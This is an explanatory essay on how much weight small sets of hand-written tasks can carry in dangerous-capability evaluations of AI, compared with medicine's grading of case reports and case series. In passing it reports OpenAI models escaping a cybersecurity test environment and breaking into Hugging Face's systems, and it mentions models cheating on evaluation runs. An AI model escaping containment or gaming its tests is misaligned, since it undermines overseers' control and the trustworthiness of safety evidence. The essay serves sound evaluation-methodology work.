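# How much weight small case series should carry in dangerous capability evaluations

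## What are small case series, and why do dangerous capability evaluations rely on them?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Developers test their new models, governments and independent groups also run some tests, and the results influence whether a developer releases a model and with what protections. Many of the tests are small. A specialist writes five, ten or twenty tasks, the model attempts them, and an expert or a grading script judges the outcome. Doctors call roughly this kind of evidence a case series, and they have long experience of how it can inform or mislead.

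### From a test score to a decision

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind builds such a test. The team starts from a threat model, a concrete account of how someone could use an AI system to cause severe harm, and works out which capabilities that would require. It then assembles tasks that represent those capabilities and tries to get the model to score highly on them, using prompts, tools or extra training. Testers call this effort elicitation. It matters because a model may fail a task that it would pass with better tools.

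Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a skill dangerous only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", so even an impressive skill may not qualify. A model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't supply centrifuges or fissile material, so the constraint that matters is still in place for most people. The same explanation could be more useful to a state that already has both.

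An evaluation score is of little use until someone has decided how to respond to it. Developers do this in safety frameworks, published documents that commit them, more or less firmly, to particular responses. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests models, surveyed twelve developers' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most set capability thresholds and compare evaluation results with them. A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator has said that safeguards or restrictions must follow. One of Anthropic's thresholds, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

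That wording contains no number, which is typical. The same review found a quantitative definition for only one of Anthropic's thresholds, a high one for AI research, and no indication of how the company would measure it. Someone therefore has to decide which result on which tasks counts as "significant help". According to Shah and colleagues, the team at DeepMind maps each threshold to a measurable score on the evaluations.

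Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. If a model reaches one of the misuse levels, Google must first judge that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at the "Critical" threshold it also requires safeguards during development. These rules keep changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was redrafting its framework, and Anthropic replaced much of its own in February. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary, though GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces parts of California, New York and European Union law back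 to frameworks of this kind.

Evaluators rule a threshold in when they conclude that a model has reached it, and rule it out when they conclude that it has not. Most evaluations have been used to rule thresholds out. Shah and colleagues call the resulting argument an "inability" safety case, which holds that the system is safe without safeguards because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Developers also rule thresholds in. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A wide range of evidence supports neither conclusion, so a test that fails to rule a threshold in does not necessarily rule it out. Google allows for this with "alert thresholds", which it designs to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

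### Case reports and case series

In medicine, a case report is a detailed account of one patient. A case series describes what happened to several patients who share something, usually a treatment or an exposure. Neither has a comparison group, which is partly why both rank low as evidence that a treatment works. If six of eight patients recover on a new drug, the series alone cannot show how many would have recovered without it.

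The value of a case series depends partly on how its patients were chosen. A consecutive series includes every eligible patient the researchers identified over a set period. A selected, or non-consecutive, series includes only some of them, perhaps those with striking outcomes or complete notes. "Six of eight" in a consecutive series is at least a true proportion for that clinic in that year. The same figure from a selected series can't be read that way, because nobody knows how many patients the author left out.

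In AI testing, the equivalent of a patient is a case, meaning one task, scenario or documented episode that someone examines in detail and judges as a unit. A small case series is a set of roughly one to thirty cases that were not drawn at random from a defined population. Several quite different activities fit this definition.

The most common kind of case is a task that a specialist writes by hand to represent one step in a threat. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared the tests that developers disclosed for their 2025 models. OpenAI put GPT-5 through five simulated network attacks. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro eight challenges covering four hacking skills, and five research-engineering tasks. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a private set of 23 hacking challenges. Each company also ran larger automated tests, some with hundreds of questions, so the small sets were rarely the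 only evidence.

Expert red-teaming, in which a specialist probes the model with adversarial questions and judges the answers, also produces cases, one per session or scenario. So do long agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal that might take a person days. Some cases are unplanned. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS treats the episode as evidence of capability as well as of lost control. It is the closest thing in the field to a case report, since it was a single event that people reconstructed afterwards.

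Almost all case series in dangerous capability evaluations are selected series. There is no complete list of the steps that could matter to a biological attack, so a specialist chooses which ones to test. A developer that published every incident of a given type from six months of monitoring would produce something closer to a consecutive series.

It is easy to overcount cases by counting repeated runs of a task separately. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each model six times on every task. Those six runs are still one case, since they mostly show how the model fares on that task. In METR's tests on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A seventh run would have added very little for most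 of these tasks.

An uplift trial, which may also be small, compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Its unit is the person, and it has the comparison group that a case series lacks. CSIS cites a 153-participant laboratory trial of mid-2025 models that found no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure. It also cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A trial with too few participants gives an imprecise estimate of the difference the model makes, while a small case series gives no estimate of it, however clear the model's performance. But a trial that gives 150 people the same task still samples only one case of the threat.

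### Why the numbers stay small

Good cases take a lot of skilled labour to write. The 130 web-research tasks in *Mind2Web 2* (2025) and their grading scripts took at least 1,000 hours of human labour, or nearly eight hours per task. *APEX-Agents* (2026), which has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, needed 256 professionals with an average of almost 13 years' experience. When other experts worked through 96 of the tasks from scratch, they found a minor fault in 10%. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) reviews tests of how models use software tools and says the cost of manual writing and custom checking has kept the most rigorous ones under 250 tasks. All of this work concerned harmless subjects, and presumably far fewer people can write and check a realistic task about a dangerous pathogen.

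Longer tasks cost more to use because they usually need a human baseline, a record of how long a skilled person takes to do the task. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), gives an example in which two baselines for each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours a task, would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and probably cost more than a million dollars. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a lower hourly cost, with one baseline of a 160-hour task costing at least $8,000. But that assumes METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would give up several weeks for that rate.

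For developers, people's time seems to be a tighter limit than the cost of running the model. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), an average attempt at a long task took 94 minutes and cost about $48, and a full run of the benchmark cost between $285 and $30,581 depending on the model. A large developer can afford that, but an outside evaluator who wants six attempts per task on several models may not be able to.

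Secrecy also keeps the sets small by preventing anyone from combining them. A detailed case about making a pathogen is itself hazardous, and any published case can end up in the next model's training data, which spoils it as a test. The Future of Life Institute notes that some of the biology questions OpenAI used on GPT-5 remain unpublished, and Anthropic's 23 hacking challenges are private. CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough for an audit without publishing instructions that would enable misuse, but this is hard to do when a task's details are what make it realistic. As a result, nobody can pool five cases at one company with eight at another to get a set of thirteen. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common testing framework, describes the closest earlier work as tied to one vendor, confined to one capability, or reported in a form that nobody can combine into a single profile.

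Evaluators also have little time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model on existing tasks, mostly because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and reviewers must check by hand for runs in which the model cheated. Writing new cases for a particular release would take far longer. Uplift trials take months. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its randomised trial of software developers also became unreliable, partly because some of them declined to take part or held back work that they expected AI to speed up.

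Evaluations also come to rely on small case series because models improve. Large automated tests are easy to repeat, but once every new model scores near the maximum, they can no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. A large benchmark can then become, in effect, a small case series. METR's suite contained 228 tasks in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, reliably solved all but about a dozen, so the estimate of its upper limit depended on those few long tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critique from that April, points out that the model's 98% success on 82 very short tasks added almost no information. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the model's estimated time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, from about 14 and a half hours to something like eight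 or twenty.

METR has tried the obvious remedy, which is to write harder tasks. But in reply to the critique, a METR researcher said that one new suite, built with the research group Epoch AI, seemed to have become partly saturated while still in development. The METR employee who estimated the cost of the baselines expects that, at the current pace, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities by mid-2027. If that is right, evaluators will rely more heavily on the few very hard cases they can still produce.

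### Three kinds of claim

How much a few cases can prove depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Suppose a model solves three of ten hand-written hacking tasks. People may draw three kinds of conclusion from this result, which require very different evidence.

One claim is that the model can do the task. A single success is enough to show this, despite the seven failures, provided the model did not find the answer online or trick the grading script. Claims of this kind are the main evidence that a model has reached a threshold, although many thresholds require more than one success. OpenAI's Critical level, for example, involves finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", which breaking into one system would not demonstrate.

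Another claim is that the model does this at a given rate, here 30%. For this claim, the failures matter as much as the successes, and so does the choice of tasks. The model succeeded on 30% of these ten tasks, but applying that rate to the hacking tasks a criminal group would face is an estimate that depends on whether the ten resemble the rest. High rates are especially hard to establish. METR publishes the task lengths at which models succeed 50% and 80% of the time, but not a 99% figure, which it says would require many more tasks.

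The last claim is that the model cannot do this kind of task. Suppose it had solved none of the ten tasks. Evaluators call this a clean result, and it is the usual basis for concluding that a model has not reached a threshold. The claim goes well beyond the evidence because it also covers untested tasks and attempts with better tools or more patience. In practice, developers often infer that a model lacks a capability because its score fell below a cutoff. That inference is only as good as the cutoff and the elicitation behind the score. Google concedes in its framework that other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting a model's capabilities than the company puts into assessing the risk, and gives this as a reason for conservative evaluations.

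## How does medicine rank case reports and case series?

Medicine has written rules for weighing evidence, and most of them place case reports and case series near the bottom. These rules, called hierarchies of evidence, rank study designs by how well each protects against misleading results. A Canadian task force on routine health checks drew one up in 1979, with three main levels, and there are now more than 80. Most deal mainly with whether a treatment works, and case series can do better on other questions.

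### The order and the reason for it

The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine publishes one of the best-known hierarchies of evidence. Its 2009 version has ten levels for studies of treatment, and these are the main ones.

| Type of evidence | Oxford level | What the step down removes |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic review of randomised trials | 1a | (top of the ranking) |
| Single randomised trial | 1b | Comparison with other trials of the same treatment |
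| Cohort study | 2b | Random assignment to treatment |
| Case-control study | 3b | Following people forward from treatment to outcome |
| Case series | 4 | A comparison group |
| Expert opinion without explicit appraisal | 5 | A record of actual patients that others can check |

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question by a stated method, which makes it harder for a reviewer to pick the favourable ones. In a randomised trial, patients are assigned to treatment at random, so the two groups tend to be alike even in ways nobody measured. A cohort study also compares treated and untreated people, but the patients and their doctors chose the treatment. If healthier patients chose it more often, the treatment will look better than it is, and statistical adjustment can correct only for differences the researchers recorded. A case-control study starts with people who already have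 the disease and people who don't, then looks back at what each group was exposed to, so it depends on old records and people's memories.

*Writing a Case Report or Case Series* (Ricks and Berebichez‐Fridman, 2026) reports that the Joanna Briggs Institute, an Australian research organisation, also puts case reports and case series at Level 4. Ricks and Berebichez‐Fridman both edit a journal that publishes case reports, yet they tell contributors not to write as though a few cases could establish that a treatment works or is safe, or how common a condition is.

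Missing safeguards against bias can make a large difference to a study's result. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of corticosteroids for patients in hospital with pneumonia. In the three trials with good safeguards, treated patients went home about one day earlier on average. In six trials with weaker safeguards, the apparent gain was 4.4 days. But weak safeguards don't always distort the result. In a review of colostrum for premature babies, the babies reached full feeds about 4.2 days sooner in the better trials and 3.5 days sooner in the worse ones. Guyatt and colleagues say that nobody knows how often a risk of bias produces actual bias, and that we probably never will. A study's place in the hierarchy therefore reflects its risk of error rather than the size of its actual error.

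### How GRADE works

The Oxford scheme moves poor trials down a level, so a careless trial does not automatically rank above every cohort study, as it would in a strict hierarchy. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) goes further and treats study design only as a starting point. More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, use or endorse it.

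Reviewers who use GRADE rate their certainty that an estimated effect is close to the true one. The rating can be high, moderate, low or very low. They rate each outcome separately, so the same trials might provide high certainty about survival and low certainty about quality of life. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low.

The reviewers then look for reasons to lower the rating. Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis (2023), in *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*, list five:

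- **Risk of bias.** The studies lacked safeguards, such as hiding from patients and assessors who received the treatment.
- **Inconsistency.** The studies disagree, and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness.** The patients, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from those that the decision is about.
- **Imprecision.** The studies are too small to pin down the effect. One trial of an antibiotic for gum disease had 28 patients, and its confidence interval included both a substantial benefit and a large harm.
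- **Publication bias.** Studies with unwelcome results may never have appeared.

Three things can also raise the rating of non-randomised evidence. One is a large effect, because a hidden difference between the groups is unlikely to explain all of it. Guyatt and colleagues suggest considering raising the rating by one level if the treatment at least doubles or halves the risk, and by two levels if it changes the risk by a factor of more than five. For example, babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who slept on their backs, which would justify raising the rating by one level.

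Another reason is a dose-response gradient, meaning that larger doses go with larger effects. Such a gradient can mislead. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but heavier smokers drank more coffee, and smoking was the real cause. The last reason applies when any remaining confounding (differences between the groups that also affect the outcome) would work against the finding. If the patients who received a drug were sicker than the others and still did better, the drug's true benefit is probably larger than it looks. *Core GRADE 4* is part of a simplified version of the system that omits this last reason.

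A case series starts with a low rating, like other non-randomised evidence, and almost always drops to very low because it lacks a comparison group. The rating is unlikely to rise again, because Guyatt and colleagues consider raising it for a large effect only when reviewers have not already lowered it for bias. They make an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found bleeding in 1.64 per thousand and perforation in 0.85 per thousand within 30 days. People who don't have a colonoscopy hardly ever suffer either in a given month, so a comparison group would have shown a rate near zero. Guyatt and colleagues regard these figures as equal to those of a rigorous trial, but the precision came from the 97,000 patients, and no small series could match it. They also make an exception for treatments with effects so dramatic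 that nobody thought a formal study worthwhile.

A "very low" rating is less damning than it sounds, because most interventions and outcomes in medicine have low or very low certainty under GRADE. Kolaski and colleagues report this and find no major improvement over time. The ratings also involve considerable judgement. In a test by GRADE's own working group, agreement between two raters rose from about 0.3 without the system to about 0.7 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Other researchers have found that agreement varies even among experienced users.

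### Strong recommendations from weak evidence

GRADE separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of a recommendation. Reviewers rate the evidence, and a guideline panel then decides what doctors should do, taking into account harms, costs and what patients want. A strong recommendation means the panel is confident the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The panel normally needs good evidence for that, but GRADE's developers have described five situations in which weak evidence can be enough. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of each.

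In a life-threatening illness, a panel may recommend a treatment that only might help. The World Health Organization recommended the drug oseltamivir for avian influenza on indirect evidence from seasonal influenza, because avian influenza kills many patients and there was no effective alternative. A panel may also advise firmly against a treatment with an uncertain benefit and a well-established harm. If two treatments seem to work equally well, it may favour the one that is clearly safer or cheaper. If it is confident that they work equally well, it may advise against one on weak evidence that it is riskier. In the fifth situation, a treatment might cause catastrophic harm. The Endocrine Society, an American medical body, recommended against testosterone for men with prostate cancer because of weak evidence that it helps the cancer spread, even though it probably improves quality of life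 for men who lack it.

In each of these situations, according to MAGICapp's guidance for guideline writers, *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, the panel would have little regret if later evidence showed that its recommendation was wrong. The amount of regret depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be, so a better estimate of the effect doesn't necessarily change the decision.

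In practice, panels often make strong recommendations on weak evidence. Chong and colleagues examined eight Irish national guidelines, which made 151 strong recommendations. Of these, 78 rested on low or very low certainty evidence and another 18 on no studies. The researchers could match about seven in ten of the 78 to one of the five situations, usually the life-threatening one. Most of the others were about local procedure, such as which organisation should be responsible for a task. But the researchers made these matches afterwards, and none of the guidelines mentioned the five situations, so it is hard to tell whether the panels had reasoned this way or had simply been confident. Chong and colleagues note that panels elsewhere have sometimes worried that doctors would ignore a weaker recommendation.

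### Judging a case series on its own terms

Since GRADE puts nearly every case series in the same category, it doesn't help much in telling a good one from a bad one. Hassan Murad and colleagues published a tool for this in 2018, and reviewers have since used it in more than a thousand systematic reviews. It has eight questions in four domains:

- **Selection.** Do the patients represent everyone the centre saw with the condition, or could the authors have left some out?
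- **Ascertainment.** Did the authors establish properly that each patient had the exposure, and that each had the outcome?
- **Causality.** Did they rule out other explanations, and did they follow the patients for long enough? For drug reactions, did the problem return when the patient took the drug again, and did it get worse at higher doses?
- **Reporting.** Is there enough detail for other researchers to repeat the work, or for doctors to apply it to their own patients?

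Alsawaf, Firwana and colleagues (2025) applied the tool to COVID-19 case reports and series in *The Methodological Quality of Case Series Published Early vs. Late*. They compared 81 publications from the first year of the pandemic with 158 later ones on long COVID, leaving out the tool's two questions about drug reactions. They expected the early publications to be worse because their authors had to work quickly.

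The early series were about as good as the later ones. Nearly all of the 239 established the exposure (99.6%) and the outcome (96.7%) adequately, 97.1% had long enough follow-up, and 91.2% gave enough detail. The only statistically significant difference between the groups was that follow-up was long enough in 100% of the later series and 91.4% of the early ones. That difference means little, because the researchers only included long COVID patients whose symptoms had lasted at least two weeks.

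Both groups did worse on the points that matter most for drawing conclusions. Only 75.3% were satisfactory on how the authors selected their cases. One report described 118 patients with lasting symptoms without saying whether these were all such patients at the clinic, or how many people had been infected, which would have let a reader estimate how common long COVID was. Of the 191 publications that reviewers judged on ruling out other causes, only 87 (45.6%) did so. In one series, 39 patients reported fatigue, breathlessness or poor concentration 48 weeks after leaving hospital, but the authors did not mention looking for other illnesses that might explain these symptoms.

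Alsawaf and colleagues, including Murad, call the overall quality very good. That seems generous, since more than half of the series they judged on whether other explanations for the main finding had been ruled out failed that question. A high average across six questions can hide a failure on the one that matters to a particular reader. A set of AI test cases could do equally well on most of these questions even if its authors never explained how they chose the tasks.

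### What happened to published suspicions

Doctors often defend case reports as early warnings, which need not prove that a drug causes harm so long as they prompt someone to find out. In *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Loke, Price and colleagues (2006) checked whether such reports were followed up. They collected the reactions reported in five medical journals in 1997, left out those already known, and searched for later studies up to 2003.

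Of the 63 suspected reactions, 52 (83%) had received no further detailed evaluation. Controlled studies supported three. Some of the other 60 may also be real, because most had not been studied closely. British drug reference books listed 48 of the drugs. The Medicines Compendium had added the suspected reaction for 15 of them and the British National Formulary for seven, though only one of the added reactions in each book had been confirmed.

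More reports did not solve the problem. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) reviewed 56 new suspected reactions to 24 drugs, which researchers had found by statistically searching large databases of reported side effects. The review found no study confirming any of them. A later study of one suspected reaction, miscarriage after antiviral drugs, found no association with adverse birth outcomes.

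An older survey gives a more favourable picture. Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, checked the first reports of suspected reactions in four journals in 1963 against what doctors knew 18 years later. Of 47 reports, 35 were clearly correct. But Venning judged 28 of the 35 convincing from the original reports alone, for instance because the reaction appeared at once or followed from the drug's known effects. The other 19 reports needed confirmation, and only seven received it.

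The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because Loke's team counted only suspicions that later controlled studies supported, while Venning also accepted reports that were persuasive in themselves. In both surveys, few of the reports that needed checking were confirmed, and confirmation could be slow. For example, a 1963 report linked oral contraceptives to heart attacks. Researchers took seven years to verify the link, and doctors did not generally accept it until 13 years after the report.

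Venning also found that more anecdotes of the same kind don't always strengthen the evidence. After a 1963 report that the blood pressure drug hydralazine might cause cancer, other doctors described further cases. Venning did not count these as confirmation, because cancer is common enough that some people taking any widely used drug will develop it. Chance is a much less plausible explanation when a rare event keeps occurring after people take a drug.

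### Defences of case reports and objections to the ranking

In a well-known 2001 defence of case reports, the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke argued that they are very sensitive to novelty. A doctor can report something odd before anyone has a theory to test, while a trial mostly answers questions somebody has already thought to ask. He accepted that many case reports turn out to be wrong. In a later essay, he proposed a second ranking, for discovery and explanation, that roughly reverses the usual one and puts case reports and case series at the top.

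Nissen and Wynn (2014), in *The clinical case report*, make a similar argument and give the usual example, thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe malformations in babies exposed to it in the womb. The first published warning was a letter to *The Lancet* in December 1961, but Nissen and Wynn note that the manufacturer had announced two weeks earlier that it would withdraw the drug, so the letter did not cause the withdrawal. They also note that for some questions, researchers have little evidence besides case reports. For example, people occasionally die suddenly while physically restrained, and it is hard to imagine an ethical trial that would explain why. Evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities are in a similar position, since nobody can run a trial in which participants carry out real attacks.

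All of this is consistent with ranking case reports low as proof that a treatment works. Nissen and Wynn agree that a case report can't establish cause and effect or show how often something happens. They also warn that a vivid story tempts readers to generalize from it.

Several philosophers object to this ranking. John Worrall argues that random assignment does not guarantee similar groups, because chance may leave the groups in any single trial different in some unmeasured way. Statisticians usually reply that the confidence interval already allows for such differences, which also matter less in larger trials. Nancy Cartwright objects that a trial shows only that a treatment worked for the people in it, and that applying the result elsewhere requires other kinds of knowledge. GRADE partly accounts for this through indirectness, but reviewers still need a source for that knowledge. Jacob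 Stegenga criticizes meta-analyses, which are at the top of the hierarchy. He argues that combining many studies involves so many choices that different teams can reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

Some defenders respond by claiming less for the hierarchy. Jeremy Howick, for example, treats it as a rule of thumb that a reader can overrule for good reason. Christopher Blunt, who wrote a doctoral thesis on these rankings in 2015, accepts that such modest versions survive the earlier criticisms but thinks they are too weak to help doctors much. He also complains that GRADE leaves out how a treatment's effects vary between patients, which doctors often need to know.

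The labels are also hard to apply consistently. Kolaski and colleagues report that even trained methodologists often disagree about what to call a study's design, and conclude that such labels can't be used to place non-randomised studies accurately in a traditional hierarchy. For instance, two of the long COVID publications that Alsawaf and colleagues counted as case series had been published as cohort studies.

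Venning's results suggest that labels such as "anecdotal" or "very low certainty" leave out much of the useful information about a report. All 47 reports were anecdotal, and a reviewer using GRADE would normally have rated them all as very low certainty, whether or not they were convincing. GRADE's defenders could reasonably answer that its ratings concern the size of an effect across many patients. A report can make it almost certain that a drug harmed one person without showing how many others it will harm.

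## When are one or a few cases enough?

Doctors adopted many treatments without a randomised trial, including insulin for diabetes, ether for anaesthesia and stitches for large wounds. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) examines what such treatments have in common and concludes that a few cases can be enough when the effect of the treatment (the signal) is very large compared with what would have happened anyway (the noise).

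### The bead in the nostril

Their main example is a child who came to a clinic with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The doctor asked for forceps, but the nurse suggested a technique called the mother's kiss, in which the mother blows into the child's mouth while the clear nostril is held shut. The bead came out within seconds.

To put a number on this, Glasziou and colleagues suppose that the bead had been stuck for two hours, or 720 periods of ten seconds. It then came out in a single ten-second period of treatment. The rate before treatment was therefore zero in 720. The rate during treatment can't be divided by zero, so they count half a success before treatment instead of none. This "half correction" also allows for the possibility that the true rate is slightly above zero.

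Rate ratio = (1/1) ÷ (0.5/720) = 1,440

They also calculate how likely a coincidence would be. If the bead was going to fall out by itself in one of those 720 periods, the chance of it doing so just as the mother blew is 1 in 720, or about 0.0014.

The ratio of 1,440 is imprecise because it depends on how long the bead had been there. If the bead had been there for only 20 minutes, the ratio would have been 240. The conclusion would be the same, and it would still hold if a bead occasionally came out with a sneeze.

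Doctors tend to report successes, which gave Glasziou and colleagues another reason to think their ratio was probably too high. They looked for a series of patients and found one, in which the technique had worked for 15 of 19 children. They considered this enough to recommend the technique without a trial. Five years later, Cook, Burton and Glasziou combined six series and found 91 successes in 152 children, or 60% (*Efficacy and safety of the “mother’s kiss” technique*, 2012). In the largest series, the technique worked for 41 of 84. Both single case reports they found described a success. The early cases correctly indicated that the technique works, but an estimate of its success rate based on them would have been far too high.

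The calculation is convincing because a stuck bead stays stuck. Glasziou and colleagues rank conditions by how easily a doctor can predict their course without treatment. Stable conditions are the easiest, followed by those that steadily get worse, such as cataracts, then those that clear up by themselves, such as colds, and finally those that come and go, such as eczema, depression and migraine. A port-wine stain (a red birthmark) that hasn't changed for ten years and fades within three months of laser treatment gives a ratio of 80. A migraine that stops after a pill is very weak evidence that the pill worked, because migraines also stop without treatment.

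Glasziou and colleagues used examples like these to derive a rule of thumb that a treatment effect is very probably real if the rate ratio is above 10 and the probability of seeing such a difference by chance is below 0.01. They chose 10 because simulations suggested that a hidden difference between treated and untreated patients would have to be implausibly strong to produce a ratio beyond about 5 to 10. The rule is stricter than GRADE's, under which reviewers may raise their rating of the evidence for a twofold effect. It would also have excluded two well-known mistakes, hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, where non-randomised studies misled doctors with ratios of only about 2. Glasziou and colleagues presented the threshold as a matter of judgement and asked for further tests of it.

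### Later checks on the rule

One of them, the Oxford surgeon Peter McCulloch, later helped to run such a test. In *Very large treatment effects in randomised trials as an empirical marker*, Nagendran, Pereira, McCulloch and colleagues searched a large database of medical reviews for cases where a randomised trial had found that a treatment changed a risk at least fivefold and a large trial had later followed up. Of 85,002 sets of results, only 44 qualified. The later trial found a smaller effect in 43 of the 44 cases, and in 19 of the 44 (43%) it found no statistically significant effect in the same direction.

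McCulloch adds in a blog post, *The role of randomised trials in surgery*, that the team tried stricter versions of the rule. It became completely reliable only when they raised the ratio to 20, and just four trials in the database met that standard. A perfect record over four trials is a very small case series, so 20 is not a well-established threshold either.

McCulloch attributes most of the failures to regression to the mean. Small trials often produce extreme results by chance, so trials selected for extreme results are mostly those in which chance exaggerated the effect. The next trial is unlikely to show as large an effect. Medical Xpress' *Most large treatment effects of medical interventions come from small studies* (2012) reports a JAMA study that found the same pattern.

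This doesn't refute the original rule, because the Oxford team tested a weaker one. They accepted a ratio of 5 and a probability of 0.05, where Glasziou and colleagues had asked for 10 and 0.01. When the first trial had a probability below 0.001, the later trial confirmed the effect in 19 of 21 cases. The trials also estimated both rates from the same few patients, so both were uncertain. The typical trial had 99 patients, of whom only 14 had the outcome in question. If 12 of those were in the untreated group and two in the treated group, the ratio would be about 6, and two more bad outcomes among the treated patients would cut it to 3. With the bead, the background rate came from hours without movement and from common knowledge about beads. A handful of cases is much safer evidence when the background rate is known independently to be close to zero.

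Regulators seem to apply something like the original threshold. A later study, *When are randomized trials unnecessary?*, looked at 134 American and European approvals of drugs and devices without randomised trials. Regulators appeared satisfied when a treatment did about ten times better than earlier treatments had. The study doesn't show that they were right to approve treatments on that basis.

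Even a dramatic result may not show whether a treatment is better than the alternatives. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses dostarlimab, a drug for a particular type of rectal cancer. In all of the first 12 patients, doctors could no longer detect the tumour after treatment. Tumours of this kind don't normally vanish by themselves, so it's hard to doubt that the drug works against them. But the result doesn't show whether patients who skip surgery will do better in the long run. Glasziou and colleagues draw the same distinction for an operation that relieves heartburn. The share of patients with abnormal test results fell from 95% to 5%, so they conclude that the operation obviously works, but that a randomised trial is needed to find out whether it works better than drugs.

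### Drug reactions that one report can prove

A single case can also be convincing without any calculation of rates if the cause leaves a distinctive trace. *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (Aronson and Hauben, 2006) describes four kinds of drug reaction that one well-documented report can prove.

In medicine, one or a few cases can be enough to show that a drug or vaccine caused an injury. Sometimes doctors find the drug itself in the damaged tissue. Some patients who take triamterene, a blood pressure drug, develop kidney stones made almost entirely of triamterene, which could not have formed without it. In other cases, the location or pattern of the injury identifies the cause, as when a cancer drug leaks out of a vein and damages the surrounding flesh. Doctors can also reproduce some reactions in a controlled test. If they suspect that a drug makes a patient's skin react to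 sunlight, they can put the drug on one patch of skin and an inactive substance on another, expose both to light, and compare them with patches that receive no light. Finally, a patient may have an infection with the same microbe that was in the product, such as the live bacteria in the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis.

Aronson and Hauben warn that a suspected drug may be an "innocent bystander". A kidney stone that contains only a little triamterene may have formed for some other reason and picked up the drug afterwards, so researchers have to measure how much of the stone is triamterene as well as detect it. They also say that even when a reaction is definitively proven, researchers need separate data to find out how common it is.

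### How case reports exposed thalidomide

Thalidomide left no such trace in the babies it harmed, so doctors had to compare cases to find the cause. The German company Chemie Grünenthal sold the drug as a sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. Limited animal tests had suggested that it was safe. The British doctor Leslie Florence raised an early suspicion about a different harm. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, Florence wrote to the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had taken the drug for eight months to two years and developed tingling in their feet and then their hands, cramps at night and sometimes poor coordination. These problems subsided when they stopped taking it.

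Meanwhile, babies were being born with phocomelia, in which the hands or feet grow almost directly from the body. The condition had been very rare, so doctors could tell from a fairly small number of cases that something had changed, but they could not tell what. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a biographical article about an American doctor who investigated the disaster, lists the explanations they considered, including heredity, pollution and nuclear radiation. In November 1961, the German geneticist Widukind Lenz connected the defects with thalidomide, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in Germany that month. William McBride suggested the same link in Australia at about the same time.

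The birth defects caused by thalidomide had such a low background rate that nobody needed a trial to see that the cases were abnormal. But the first known case dated from 1956, and doctors around the world reported about 3,000 more over the next five years. According to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*, some 10,000 affected children had been born by the time the drug was off the market in most countries. Doctors could tell from the rarity of the defects that there was a cause to find, but they identified it only after someone asked what the mothers had taken.

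### What one success by a model proves

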